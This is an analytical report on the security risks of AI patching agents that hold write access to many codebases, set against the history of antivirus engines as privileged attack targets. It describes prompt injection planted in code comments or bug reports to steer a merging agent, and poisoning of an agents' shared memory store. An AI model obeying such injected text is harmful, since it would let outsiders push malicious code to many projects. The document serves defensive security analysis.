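# AI security agents with write access to many codebases: targets for attack and sources of shared error

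## Why one patching agent can put many codebases at risk

A patching agent is an AI system that finds a security flaw in a program, or receives a report of one, writes a code change to fix it, and tests or submits that change. Developers keep a program's source code, called its codebase, in a repository, which also stores the history of every change. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) observes that large language models can now find flaws, write patches and review code at a speed and scale that no human team can match. That explains much of their appeal to companies and to open source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

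One agent can serve thousands of codebases, and some agents have write access, meaning permission to change a repository's contents. An attacker who takes control of such an agent might gain access to every codebase it can change, and a mistake by the agent might appear in all of them. Whether relying on one such agent is worse than having a thousand small agents, each with its own weaknesses, depends on what the agent is allowed to do and on a calculation of the risk in each case.

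### From flaw to release

Suppose an agent reads the code of a library that opens image files and finds that a malformed image makes the library overwrite memory it should not touch. To show that the flaw is real, the agent builds a proof of concept, an input that demonstrates the flaw, and now it needs permission to run code as well as read it. If the machine it uses holds a credential (a token, key or password that lets its holder act with someone's permissions), the code that runs there may be able to take it. *Demystifying AI Exploits*, guidance from the security firm Mandiant (Czarniak, 2026), therefore recommends strictly isolated containers with few privileges.

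The agent's operator then sends a private report to the maintainers, the people responsible for the project. Many findings are dropped at this stage. In a pilot described in Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open source infrastructure software, warns in *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that maintainers will give low priority to reports without a proof of concept. It also advises finders to attach an example fix as a pull request, a proposed code change that is reviewed before being merged into the program. The maintainers know the codebase better and may use a model of their own, so the fix they adopt may be quite different from the example.

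Proposing a change requires very little permission. In GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, the lowest role, Read, lets its holder copy a repository, edit the copy and submit the changes as a pull request. Merging requires the Write role. Forgejo, another code-hosting system, has the same requirements, according to its *Repository Permissions*.

On GitHub, the Write role lets its holder merge pull requests, push changes directly, give approvals that count towards a required review, edit automated workflows, replace the stored credentials those workflows use, and publish releases. An operator who relies on the standard roles and wants an agent to merge its own fixes must therefore give it all of these permissions. Project owners can limit the damage by protecting the main branch so that only an administrator can merge a pull request without an approving review. *Strategies for the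 Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, advises treating write access as a high risk in all cases and having a second developer review each patch before the merge.

After a merge, the code goes through the build pipeline (CI/CD), the automated jobs that test, package and release software whenever its code changes. If a merge automatically triggers a release, an agent that can merge can in effect also release software, whatever its formal permissions. The pipeline can also weaken the boundary between proposing changes and writing to the codebase. Chandramouli and colleagues warn that an outsider's pull request can extract credentials stored in the pipeline if the repository is badly configured.

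| Permission | Steps it covers | Lowest standard GitHub role | What an attacker gains from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Finding the flaw | Read | Sight of private code and unrepaired flaws |
| Run code | Proof of concept, testing the patch | None; depends on the machine | Any data and credentials on that machine |
| Propose | Pull request from a copy | Read | A chance to deceive the reviewer |
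| Merge | Accepting the change | Write | Control over the program's code |
| Release | Publishing the new version | Write | Delivery to everyone who installs it |

Time pressure gives operators a reason to move agents down this table. Czarniak cites a mean time-to-exploit of minus seven days, meaning attackers often use a flaw a week before any patch exists. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, and his call for faster patching and release. Human review slows patching, but it is also the step at which a person might notice a bad patch.

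### Three ways to fail

An attacker may take control of the agent's operator or steal its credentials, and then act with the agent's permissions. Credentials can be long-lived. A GitHub deploy key, which grants access to a single repository, keeps working for whoever holds it even after that person leaves the organisation. This kind of attack is a supply-chain compromise, which reaches its victims through software or a service they already trust. Chandramouli and colleagues divide it into three stages, in which attackers compromise an element of the chain, spread the altered software, and exploit the eventual target. They say it appeals to attackers because it opens a way into well-guarded organisations through a less secure but legitimate channel, and because it does widespread damage quickly. Its capacity for such damage depends on reach, the number and importance of the systems that one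 compromised or faulty component can affect.

An attacker can also mislead the agent through what it reads, without stealing anything. Prompt injection is text written so that an AI model reading it will treat it as an instruction. Czarniak advises security teams to treat the codebase as untrusted input, because such text can sit in a source-code comment or a third-party component. It could also sit in a bug report, which anyone with GitHub's Read role can file. Prompt injection is dangerous because it lets someone who is only allowed to comment use an agent that is allowed to merge. The damage can spread from one repository to others if the agent's credential gives access to them, so Czarniak recommends short-lived tokens tied to a single repository and branch.

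The agent may also make mistakes even when no attacker is involved. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler lists the usual ones: a patch may cover a special case and leave the rest of the flaw open, introduce a new flaw, or break something that worked. On PatchBench, a 2026 test of repairs to C and C++ code, the best agent solved 59% of the tasks. A shared failure is one fault that appears in many places at once because they all rely on the same component.

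Error and attack can overlap, since an attacker may later exploit an honest mistake. Chandramouli and colleagues separate them by intent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026), draws a distinction that is more useful for counting losses. The probability of an accident does not depend on how the system is arranged, whereas an attacker studies the arrangement before choosing where and when to strike.

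### The arithmetic of concentration

Suppose 1,000 codebases either have one agent each, with the agents failing independently, or all share a single agent. Suppose also that each agent has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, and that when an agent is compromised, every codebase it can change is compromised too.

Both arrangements lose an average of 10 codebases a year (1,000 × 1% with separate agents, 1% × 1,000 with a shared agent). Separate agents lose between 4 and 16 in about 96 years out of 100. The shared agent loses none in 99 years out of 100 and all 1,000 in the remaining year. The chance of losing all 1,000 at least once in a decade is just under 10%. Nagaraj and Lee measure risk to a financial system by looking only at the worst 1% of years. In those years, separate agents lose about 19 codebases and the shared agent loses 1,000.

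So concentration by itself changes the spread of losses but not their average. The spread matters a great deal if the people who clean up after attacks can handle ten cases in a year but not a thousand in a week.

Real agents will seldom be as independent as the first arrangement assumes, since many run on the same few models. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the failures of any two agents raises the standard deviation of yearly losses from about 3 codebases to about 32, while the average stays at 10. If a thousand installations all take their credentials from one operator's server, an attacker who captures that server can compromise them all at once, as if they were a single agent.

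### What moves the average

The calculation held the 1% fixed. An attacker who can choose will not leave it fixed, because the shared agent offers a thousand times the prize. Nagaraj and Lee work out when the prize decides the matter, and a simplified version of their result is short. Let each codebase be worth *v* to the attacker, and let the shared agent cost *C* more to break into than a small one, counting the added risk of arrest or retaliation. With *N* codebases behind it, the shared agent is the better target when

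*N* × *v* − *C* > *v*, or equivalently *N* > 1 + *C*/*v*.

If breaking into the shared agent takes as much effort as breaking into 201 codebases separately, the agent becomes the better target once it covers more than 201 codebases, and at 1,000 it is clearly better. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models attack and defence as a game in which attackers choose similarly. They pursue the target with the highest product of value and chance of success, which may not be the weakest defender.

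Attackers also try harder when more codebases depend on the agent. When Nagaraj and Lee let the attacker choose how much effort to make, with a cost that rises increasingly steeply, the probability of attack grows in proportion to the number of dependent codebases until it reaches certainty. Up to that point, doubling the number of codebases doubles both the probability of the loss and its size, so the average loss quadruples.

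These results assume that *C* stays fixed as *N* grows. But an operator with more customers has more money for defence. If the income from each added codebase funds enough protection to raise the attacker's cost by at least *v*, the threshold is never crossed. Nagaraj and Lee also accept that a profit-seeking criminal may prefer many small, quiet targets to a large one that would draw police attention. They think the large target appeals mainly to attackers who care little about cost, such as a state preparing for disruption.

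Pooling can improve defence in other ways. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of spam filters, where one filter that learns from a very large number of users is stronger than any those users would build themselves. It also warns that centralisation "raises the stakes if central systems are compromised". Bono argues that detection across many organisations is a public good, which each organisation undersupplies because most of the benefit goes to others. A single operator who watches 1,000 repositories avoids that problem. But Bono concedes a limit that is directly relevant to patching agents. When a supplier is compromised, the compromise spreads to its customers automatically, and pooled detection can help only against what the attacker does afterwards.

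Dividing defence among more parties can help or hurt, depending on how many parties there are and how much the systems depend on one another. In the models of *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), dividing the defence of heavily interdependent systems among a moderate number of parties led to serious underinvestment, but dividing it very finely came close to the best possible result. When the systems depended only weakly on one another, finer division tended to lead to overspending.

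Average loss is the number of codebases multiplied by the chance of compromise. The number of codebases is the same whether one shared agent or many small agents patch them, so the shared agent has a lower average loss exactly when it is less likely to be compromised than a typical small agent. It does not have to be a thousand times safer to match their average loss.

In Bono's model, the odds of a breach rise in proportion to the strength of the attack and fall in proportion to the strength of the defence, so concentration leaves the average loss unchanged if it multiplies both by the same factor. If it makes attacks 50 times stronger and the defence 20 times stronger, the odds go from 1:99 to 2.5:99, and the average loss rises from 10 codebases a year to about 25. If the defence is instead 100 times stronger, the average falls to about 5 a year, but all 1,000 codebases are still breached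 at once, roughly every 200 years.

These multipliers and the 1% are all invented. Nagaraj and Lee call their own parameters illustrative and count the attacker's capability among the hardest to estimate. They argue that past incidents are a poor guide to it because most recorded attacks come from the kind of attacker who avoids large shared targets. A long period without recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that the shared agent is safe. It is easier to establish how many codebases one agent can change and what permissions it holds in each, because operators publish some of this information.

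## What the patching agents in use in 2026 are allowed to do

OpenAI and Google both offer patching agents to customers. Both companies say their agents scan large amounts of code, but they publish much less about the code the agents can change. In both companies' products, the agent normally proposes a fix and a person decides whether to apply it, but the agent's credentials and settings can allow it to do more.

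### Codex Security and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Codex Security in March 2026 after testing it privately under the name Aardvark. A customer connects a GitHub repository, and the agent writes a threat model, which describes where attackers could get into the program, which data is sensitive and what the program trusts. The customer can correct the threat model. The agent then works backwards through the repository's commit history, looks for flaws, and tries to reproduce them in an isolated environment before proposing patches.

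OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* says that the customer creates the pull request from the page that describes the finding. The company's help page *Codex Security* says that the product "does not automatically modify your code". It advises teams to review the resulting pull requests as they would any others and to run Codex Code Review, another OpenAI product, on them. A second model from the same company may well miss the same problems as the first.

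Neither guide lists the GitHub permissions that the connection needs. Codex Security works through Codex Cloud, the hosted version of OpenAI's coding agent, which OpenAI runs in its own isolated containers. In the OpenAI forum thread *Agent unable to write to GitHub*, a user quotes GitHub's permission screen for the Codex connector, which shows read and write access to "actions, code, issues, pull requests, and workflows". This is one person's report about the general coding agent, and the user was complaining that the agent still could not open a pull request. But the access shown is consistent with OpenAI's own documents. *Connecting GitHub to ChatGPT* says that the ChatGPT app can only read repositories, while Codex can push code to them. According to *Codex code review in GitHub*, a user can ask the agent in a comment to fix a problem, and the agent can push the fix to the pull request's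 branch if it has permission.

Codex Security depends on Codex Cloud, which suggests that it uses the same connector. If so, it holds a credential that can change code, even though the product only proposes changes. Other companies' tools have similar requirements. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, needs only read access for its managed scans, but Semgrep's *SCM permissions* lists write access and permission to open pull requests as additional requirements for automatic fixes. The GitHub app for Anthropic's Claude uses access to repository contents, pull requests and issues. According to Anthropic's *Security* (2025), it also requests access to workflows, actions and checks for planned features. A person outside a project can propose a change with GitHub's Read role, but a hosted agent may need write access to propose fixes.

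Customers can choose narrower permissions. In a sample pipeline that OpenAI publishes for its Codex Security plugin, the job that runs the security review can only read the repository. A separate job posts the results as a comment and never receives the key to OpenAI's models.

The plugin is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider programme for security teams, which also gives approved users models with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI's *Frontier AI for cyber defenders* advertises patches tested "directly in your repositories, with scoped access, monitoring, and review", but does not define the scopes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) urged Daybreak customers to stop running the agent in full-access mode and recommended an automatic review mode, which evaluates actions that need elevated permissions and can block those likely to be destructive.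 Evidently some customers had combined the least restricted models with the widest permissions. In the recommended mode, software approves actions that a person might otherwise have checked.

OpenAI has since tried to build some of the limits into the model. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, its announcement of 5 November 2026, introduces a model trained to find flaws and develop fixes while staying within the scope researchers set. Such training might stop the agent from misusing a broad credential, but it does not stop a thief from using the credential without the agent.

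In the 30 days before its launch, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical flaws. By 22 June, it had scanned over 30 million commits across more than 30,000 codebases, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks had marked over 500,000.

OpenAI does not say how many of those fixes Codex Security wrote, or in how many of the 30,000 codebases it could have done so. An attacker with OpenAI's credentials might be able to change more than 30,000 codebases, because the connector may also cover repositories whose owners use Codex for ordinary programming and have never run a security scan.

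### CodeMender

Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender as a research project in October 2025. By then it had contributed 72 fixes to open source projects under human supervision, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Google released a public preview of a managed version to customers in July 2026. It was still a preview in November, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*.

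CodeMender finds flaws itself or imports a list from another scanner, then builds the program, tries to exploit each flaw, and writes and tests a patch. The model and the logic that directs it run on Google's servers, while a client program on the customer's computer or build pipeline reads files, runs commands and edits code for the agent. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the hosted agent never copies the whole repository. The client sends it selected files or snippets, proposed patches and command results, and Google deletes the session data within seven days.

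This arrangement leaves less in one place for an attacker to read. Codex Security customers, by contrast, review their findings on OpenAI's website, and an attacker who could read those pages across many customers would have a list of unpatched flaws even without write access.

Google's documents on CodeMender list no permission to open or merge pull requests. Google Cloud's *Install and configure the CLI* requires only a cloud role that lets the user run agent sessions. CodeMender edits the copy of the code on the customer's machine, and according to Poireault, the fixes reach development pipelines as diffs for review. The agent's access to the repository therefore depends on the credentials available on the machine where it runs. A developer's laptop or a build pipeline may hold credentials that can push code.

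By default, the client asks a person before it changes a file or runs a command, although the configuration guide is inconsistent about file changes, listing confirmation as off and then describing it as on by default. Customers can turn off these confirmations for pipelines that run unattended. The client also has a sandbox that confines the agent to certain folders and blocks its network access, but it is off by default, so the agent's tools run directly on the customer's system. In November, Google announced human checks on local writes and commands, and an option to test exploits in a sandbox or an isolated virtual machine.

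An attacker who took over the hosted agent could try to send commands to every connected client. Developers at their own terminals would have to approve each command, but in an unattended pipeline with confirmations off and no sandbox, little on the client would stop the commands from running. The risk therefore depends more on how many customers have turned off confirmations than on how many have installed CodeMender, and Google publishes neither number. Customers who keep the default settings also use the same model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a systematic error in it could produce similar bad patches on otherwise unconnected machines.

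### Agents inside Google and OpenAI

Both companies also use patching agents on their own systems, where they control every step from the first scan to the running service. In *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure*, Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan (2026) report that agents scan every change to the hundreds of millions of lines of code that Google deploys on its infrastructure. They say this stops hundreds of flaws a month from reaching the codebase or live services.

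*Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Betz and Shah, 2026) describes how Google Cloud's agents write patches. One agent reproduces the crash in a sandbox, a second traces its cause, a third writes a fix, and a fourth rebuilds the program and runs its tests. Only fixes that pass go to a human reviewer. A separate system checks the configuration of live services against Google's security standards and automatically starts an agent to repair any violation it finds. Betz and Shah mention no reviewer for those repairs. A configuration change can take down a service or expose it to attack, just as a code change can. This may therefore be the widest permission either company describes, although Betz and Shah do not say which settings the agents can change.

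The same system has a shared memory. After a task ends, an agent studies the logs and human feedback and saves successful methods to a global store, from which Google loads them into later agents. Betz and Shah credit this with more successful fixes. The store would also pass a mistaken lesson, or one planted by an attacker, to every later agent that loaded it.

OpenAI's internal operation, the Defense Factory, grew out of an urgent security sprint that involved more than 250 people and covered over 100 service areas. According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, the company's Codex agent wrote all the patches in environments that OpenAI discards after each run. OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of the fixes, a rate that includes only the mistakes someone noticed.

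OpenAI started with small batches and human review, then removed manual steps as the results improved. It expanded the agents' workload separately from their permissions, so an agent can investigate more flaws without gaining write access to more repositories. OpenAI's workflow includes human review before an authorised deployment, but elsewhere the company writes that people review "consequential changes", and it does not define "consequential". If a model helps decide which changes are consequential, it also influences which ones a person sees.

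### Patch the Planet

In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security firm Trail of Bits, human security researchers check the agents' findings and patches and remove duplicates before anything reaches a maintainer. OpenAI pays the researchers to work with the maintainers of open source projects and gives them Codex Security and its most capable models.

In the first week the team opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*. Maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests by the time Trail of Bits published the figures. The public count leaves out most of the flaws the team reported privately and includes work that had little to do with patching, such as new tests and features. The maintainers of the web library aiohttp wrote and merged all eight of its fixes themselves.

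Neither organisation describes giving an agent permission to merge. A compromised agent in this programme would have to get a bad patch past a researcher and then a maintainer. However, OpenAI also gives participating projects credits for automating maintenance and release work. A project that spends these credits on an agent with release permissions takes on a much larger risk than one that only receives pull requests.

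Maintainers also stayed in charge in the programme's most serious published case. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, an update of 21 October 2026, describes critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. One of OpenAI's partners found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release over two months of coordinated work. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI drew on this experience for a five-stage disclosure plan in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

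| System | Published scale | What happens to a fix | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Security | Over 30,000 codebases scanned by June 2026 | Customer can turn it into a pull request | Customer's reviewers |
| CodeMender | 72 open source fixes in the research phase; no customer total | Client edits files on the customer's machine | Customer, unless confirmations are off |
| Google's internal code patching | Hundreds of millions of lines scanned | Goes to review after automatic tests | Human reviewer |
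| Google's configuration repair | Not stated | Repair starts automatically | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Defense Factory | Over 100 service areas covered | Deployment after review | People, for "consequential" changes |
| Patch the Planet | 64 pull requests to 19 projects in the first week | Pull request or private report | Project's maintainers |

### How developers set permissions in practice

Customers can change the default settings that determine what an agent may do. To see what developers choose, UpGuard, a security company, analysed more than 18,000 configuration files for AI coding agents in public GitHub repositories. *Developers' AI agents pose rising software supply risks* (Salmon, 2026) reports that nearly 20% of the files let the agent save changes to the main code repository without human review. One in five developers allowed unrestricted file deletion, and about 14% of the files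 let the agent run any Python code.

The survey covers all kinds of coding agents, and developers who publish their configuration files may differ from companies that buy a security product. A configuration file also cannot override a GitHub rule that blocks unreviewed changes to the main branch, so some of these agents may be able to do less than their files allow. UpGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells software for finding excessive permissions. Even so, a substantial minority of developers had removed the approval step that the makers of patching agents rely on. If CodeMender's customers did the same at half that rate, one installation in ten would change files without approval.

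### The argument from speed

Developers have a serious reason to remove approval steps, because agents find flaws faster than people can check and repair them. OpenAI now calls patching the bottleneck, and Trail of Bits writes that "finding the bugs is now the easy part." In August, OpenAI reported that one of its models had found over 400 flaws that could let an attacker gain higher privileges, all in a single operating system kernel. Many open source projects have few people to handle so many flaws. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

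Attackers are also getting faster. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a program that Google's threat researchers found on an exposed server. The program compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch, works out which flaw the patch fixed, and writes and runs an exploit for it, all without a human. The server also held data stolen from victims. Two months earlier, Google's researchers had said they had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

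Riley also describes two flaws in PaperCut's print management software. Security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, attackers were hitting hundreds of organisations with exploits that investigators believe they built with language models. If a fix waits a week for review after a flaw becomes public, attackers may exploit the flaw while the reviewer guards against a bad patch. An agent that can merge, release and install fixes across thousands of waiting codebases could prevent a great deal of harm, even if some of its patches are wrong.

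This argument is strong once a flaw or its patch is public. It is weaker before then, because an attacker who works by comparing versions has nothing to compare while the fix is private. Waiting still carries some risk because someone else may find the same flaw, as the security company Wiz did independently with both of the PHP flaws that OpenAI's coalition was handling. But human approval can be quick. The aiohttp maintainers merged their eight fixes within hours, seven of them within five.

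Merging fixes faster can help attackers, because in an open source project the merge usually makes the fix public, and users remain exposed until they install the new version. If an agent merges a fix in a minute and users take a month to update, attackers have almost the whole month to use the patch to develop an attack. Follow-up checks at OpenAI also found that fixes could be merged without having reached all of the company's systems.

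Speed is therefore the strongest reason for wide permissions inside a single organisation that can merge, release and install a fix in quick succession, as Google and OpenAI can on their own systems. It is a much weaker reason for letting an outside agent merge into thousands of other people's repositories, because that agent can publish a fix quickly but usually cannot make anyone install it.

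## Antivirus software as a target

Antivirus software, sold long before patching agents, reads files from strangers and has permission to change almost anything on the machine. *Attacking Antivirus* (Xue, 2008) argued that vendors and users paid too little attention to the security of the antivirus software itself. Since then, researchers have published many flaws in such software, and attackers have exploited at least a few.

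### Why scanning a file can be dangerous

The core of an antivirus product is its engine, which opens files and checks whether they are malicious. When real-time protection is on, the engine does this automatically, often before the user has opened the files. To read a file's contents, the engine needs a parser, which is code that interprets one file format. *Breaking Antivirus Software* (Koret, 2014) gives a partial list of 22 formats that an engine must support, from ZIP archives to icons.

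The engine has a harder job than the program that normally opens the file. A PDF reader can refuse a malformed document, but the engine has to examine it because the malformed part may be the attack. Koret adds that customers demand support for a new format as soon as attackers start using it, and that slow vendors lose customers to competitors. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to write parsers quickly.

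Vendors wrote almost all engines in C or C++ for speed. In these languages, the programmer must check that data fits into the memory reserved for it. If a parser relies on a false size stated in the file, it may write past the end of that memory. An attacker who chooses the excess data carefully can make the engine run the attacker's code.

That code then runs with the engine's privileges. Most engines run under the most powerful account on the machine (SYSTEM or LocalSystem on Windows, root on Linux and macOS) because they have to inspect everything. An attacker who sends an ordinary malicious document usually has to persuade someone to open it and then find a way to gain higher privileges. A flaw in the engine can make both steps unnecessary.

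### Flaws found between 2013 and 2021

Koret, a researcher at the security company Coseinc, began looking for such flaws in 2013. His main method was fuzzing, or feeding a program many randomly altered files and watching for crashes. With no more than ten machines, he found flaws in 16 of the roughly 19 engines and products he tested. Taking over any engine he tested gave him root or SYSTEM privileges.

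The flaws varied a lot in severity. Some only made the engine hang, and others required the attacker to have access to the machine already. Repair times also varied. ClamAV, Avast and ESET fixed flaws that Koret reported, while Panda fixed only some. BitDefender made no change after he showed publicly that its product lacked a standard memory protection. But he contacted only a handful of vendors and refused to give the others his research for free, so his results are a poor measure of how quickly the industry could have responded.

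Some of these flaws affected several companies' products at once, because F-Secure, G-Data, Qihoo 360 and others had built BitDefender's engine into their own software. A customer who switched from one of these brands to another might still have been exposed to the same flaw.

In 2016, Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, disclosed several critical flaws in Symantec's antivirus engine. Ormandy (2016) wrote that they affected every Symantec and Norton antivirus product. Fortune (2016) counted 17 enterprise products and eight for consumers and small businesses. An attacker only had to email a file or send a link, and the attacker's code would then run as SYSTEM on Windows and as root elsewhere. One flaw was in code that Symantec ran inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Since no user had to do anything, malicious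 code could have spread between machines by itself.

Ormandy also found that Symantec used open source code it had not updated for at least seven years. Dozens of publicly known flaws in that code affected Symantec's products, and exploits for some of those flaws had been published. Symantec released its advisory on the day Ormandy published, according to eWeek. Project Zero gives vendors 90 days before it publishes, so the repair probably took less than three months, and Ormandy thanked Symantec for its speed. However, some products could not update themselves, and administrators had to install the fix.

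Microsoft was much faster the following year. Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found a flaw in the Microsoft Malware Protection Engine on Saturday 6 May 2017, and Microsoft released a fix on Monday 8 May, according to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017). The engine's JavaScript interpreter ran untrusted scripts as SYSTEM with no sandbox. In its security advisory, Microsoft (2017) listed Windows Defender, Security Essentials, Exchange Server 2013 and several other products as affected. It said that most machines would receive the fix automatically within 48 hours and that it knew of no attacks.

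Attackers did exploit a later flaw in the same engine, CVE-2021-1647. Microsoft released a fix on 12 January 2021, and CERT-EU's *Microsoft Defender Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2021) reported the next day that attackers were already using the flaw. Stone's *CVE-2021-1647* traces the flaw to the code that unpacks compressed programs. That code checked whether one memory address was lower than the one before it, but overlooked the case where the two were equal. The date of the anonymous report that alerted Microsoft is not public, so outsiders can't tell how long the fix took.

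| Case | Privilege gained | Products affected | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koret's survey, 2013–2014 | Root or SYSTEM | 16 of about 19 engines and products | Varied; some flaws remained after publication |
| Symantec and Norton, 2016 | SYSTEM or root; the Windows kernel for one flaw | 17 enterprise and 8 Norton products | Probably under 90 days |
| Microsoft engine, 2017 | LocalSystem | Windows Defender, Exchange Server 2013 and others | 2 days, then up to 48 hours to install |
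| CVE-2021-1647 | SYSTEM | Windows Defender, Security Essentials and others | Unknown; attacks began before the fix |

In three of these cases, researchers found the flaws before anyone had reported an attack, so the cases don't show that criminals were routinely breaking in through antivirus engines. But the lack of known attacks was not very reassuring. Microsoft wrote in 2018 that it had seen no attacks in the wild on Windows Defender (Simek, 2018, *Windows Defender Can Now Run in a Sandbox*), a little over two years before the January 2021 fix.

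The two Microsoft cases also show the advantage of one supplier with wide reach. Microsoft could repair most of the affected machines within days because it could already update their software automatically. It typically updates the engine once a month and the list of known threats three times a day. A thousand small vendors with flaws of their own would probably have taken much longer to fix them.

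### Sandboxing and its limits

In 2014, Koret advised vendors to separate reading a file from interpreting it. An engine needs high privileges to obtain a file but not to parse it. A privileged process can therefore pass the contents to a second process that parses them with very few permissions. An attacker who takes over the parser then has to find another flaw to escape.

In October 2018, Microsoft released a version of Windows Defender that scans untrusted files in a sandbox with low privileges. A separate process keeps the permissions needed to act on the results. At first, only people who tested early versions of Windows and those who switched the sandbox on themselves could use it (Sheridan, 2018, *Windows Defender*).

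Stone found in 2021 that the sandbox was still off by default on the Windows 10 machines she examined, so the attackers who used CVE-2021-1647 did not need to escape it. In its guide *Run Microsoft Defender Antivirus in a sandbox*, Microsoft still tells administrators to enable it manually. The guide discusses at length how to keep the sandbox from slowing down the machine. Google's CodeMender also leaves its sandbox off by default.

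Microsoft has since worked on moving other vendors' security software out of the Windows kernel. It announced a preview of the necessary tools in June 2025, about a year after a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows machines. A flaw in software outside the kernel can still be serious, but it is less likely to give an attacker control of the whole operating system.

Attackers have continued to exploit security products, though often through parts other than the scanning engine. In April 2025, Kaspersky's researchers reported that a group called ToddyCat had exploited a flaw in ESET's command-line scanner to load malicious code, using a trusted program to hide it, though the group first needed administrator rights. In August 2025, Trend Micro reported attempts to exploit the console that companies use to manage its Apex One protection on all their machines. The following month,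 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to check their Cisco firewalls for signs of a break-in. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a scanner that looks for known flaws in software.

An attacker gains more from breaking into a management console than into a single antivirus engine, because one break-in can affect every machine the console controls. The operator of a patching agent has a similar central position, and a sandbox around the agent does not protect the server that stores the agent's credentials.

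### Kaspersky and trust in the supplier

A sandbox also doesn't protect customers from the supplier, who writes both the sandbox and its updates. Customers have to trust that the supplier is honest, that nobody can force it to act against them, and that nobody else can send updates in its name. Koret found that software from the Russian vendor Dr.Web downloaded updates over an unencrypted connection and checked them only with a simple checksum, which detects accidental damage but not deliberate changes. Someone on the same local network could have sent a fake update that replaced part of the engine. Dr.Web later fixed this.

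The US government worried that the Russian state might use the legitimate access of Kaspersky, another Russian antivirus company. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to find Kaspersky's products on their systems and begin removing them within 90 days. The department issued the order, Binding Operational Directive 17-01, because of the software's broad access to files, its high privileges, some Kaspersky officials' ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that could compel the company to help. Congress then passed its own ban on government use. Kaspersky sued, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in 2018.

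In June 2024, the Department of Commerce extended the restrictions to private customers. It banned new sales of Kaspersky software in the United States from 20 July and updates from 29 September. The department argued that Russia could use Kaspersky to install malicious software or withhold updates. The ban on updates made existing copies much less useful, since antivirus software needs frequent updates to recognise new threats.

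Public evidence of actual misuse is limited. In October 2017, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Russian hackers had stolen secret material from the home computer of a National Security Agency contractor after identifying the files through Kaspersky's software. Kaspersky replied that its product had detected hacking tools on such a computer in 2014 and had sent an archive to the company for analysis, as it was designed to do. An analyst found secret source code in the archive, and the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered it deleted. The company said that it had not shared the files with anyone, and that the computer also had a backdoor from pirated software through which others could have taken them.

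The US government has not published proof that Kaspersky knowingly helped Russian intelligence. The company said in 2024 that the Commerce Department had acted on geopolitics and theoretical concerns, without thoroughly examining its products. It had also opened its source code to outside review and moved some of its data processing to Switzerland. But a code review covers only the version reviewed, so it cannot rule out a harmful change in a later update. Even by Kaspersky's own account, secret American code reached the company unintentionally through a normal feature of its product.

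### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US courts are considering when an American AI company counts as a supply-chain risk. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its model Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk.

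The Pentagon relied on two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief to the appeals court. As a result, two courts have ruled on closely related designations and reached opposite conclusions.

Under Secretary Emil Michael made the main security argument in a four-page Pentagon memo. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

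The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this on 27 August. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. To change the model's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

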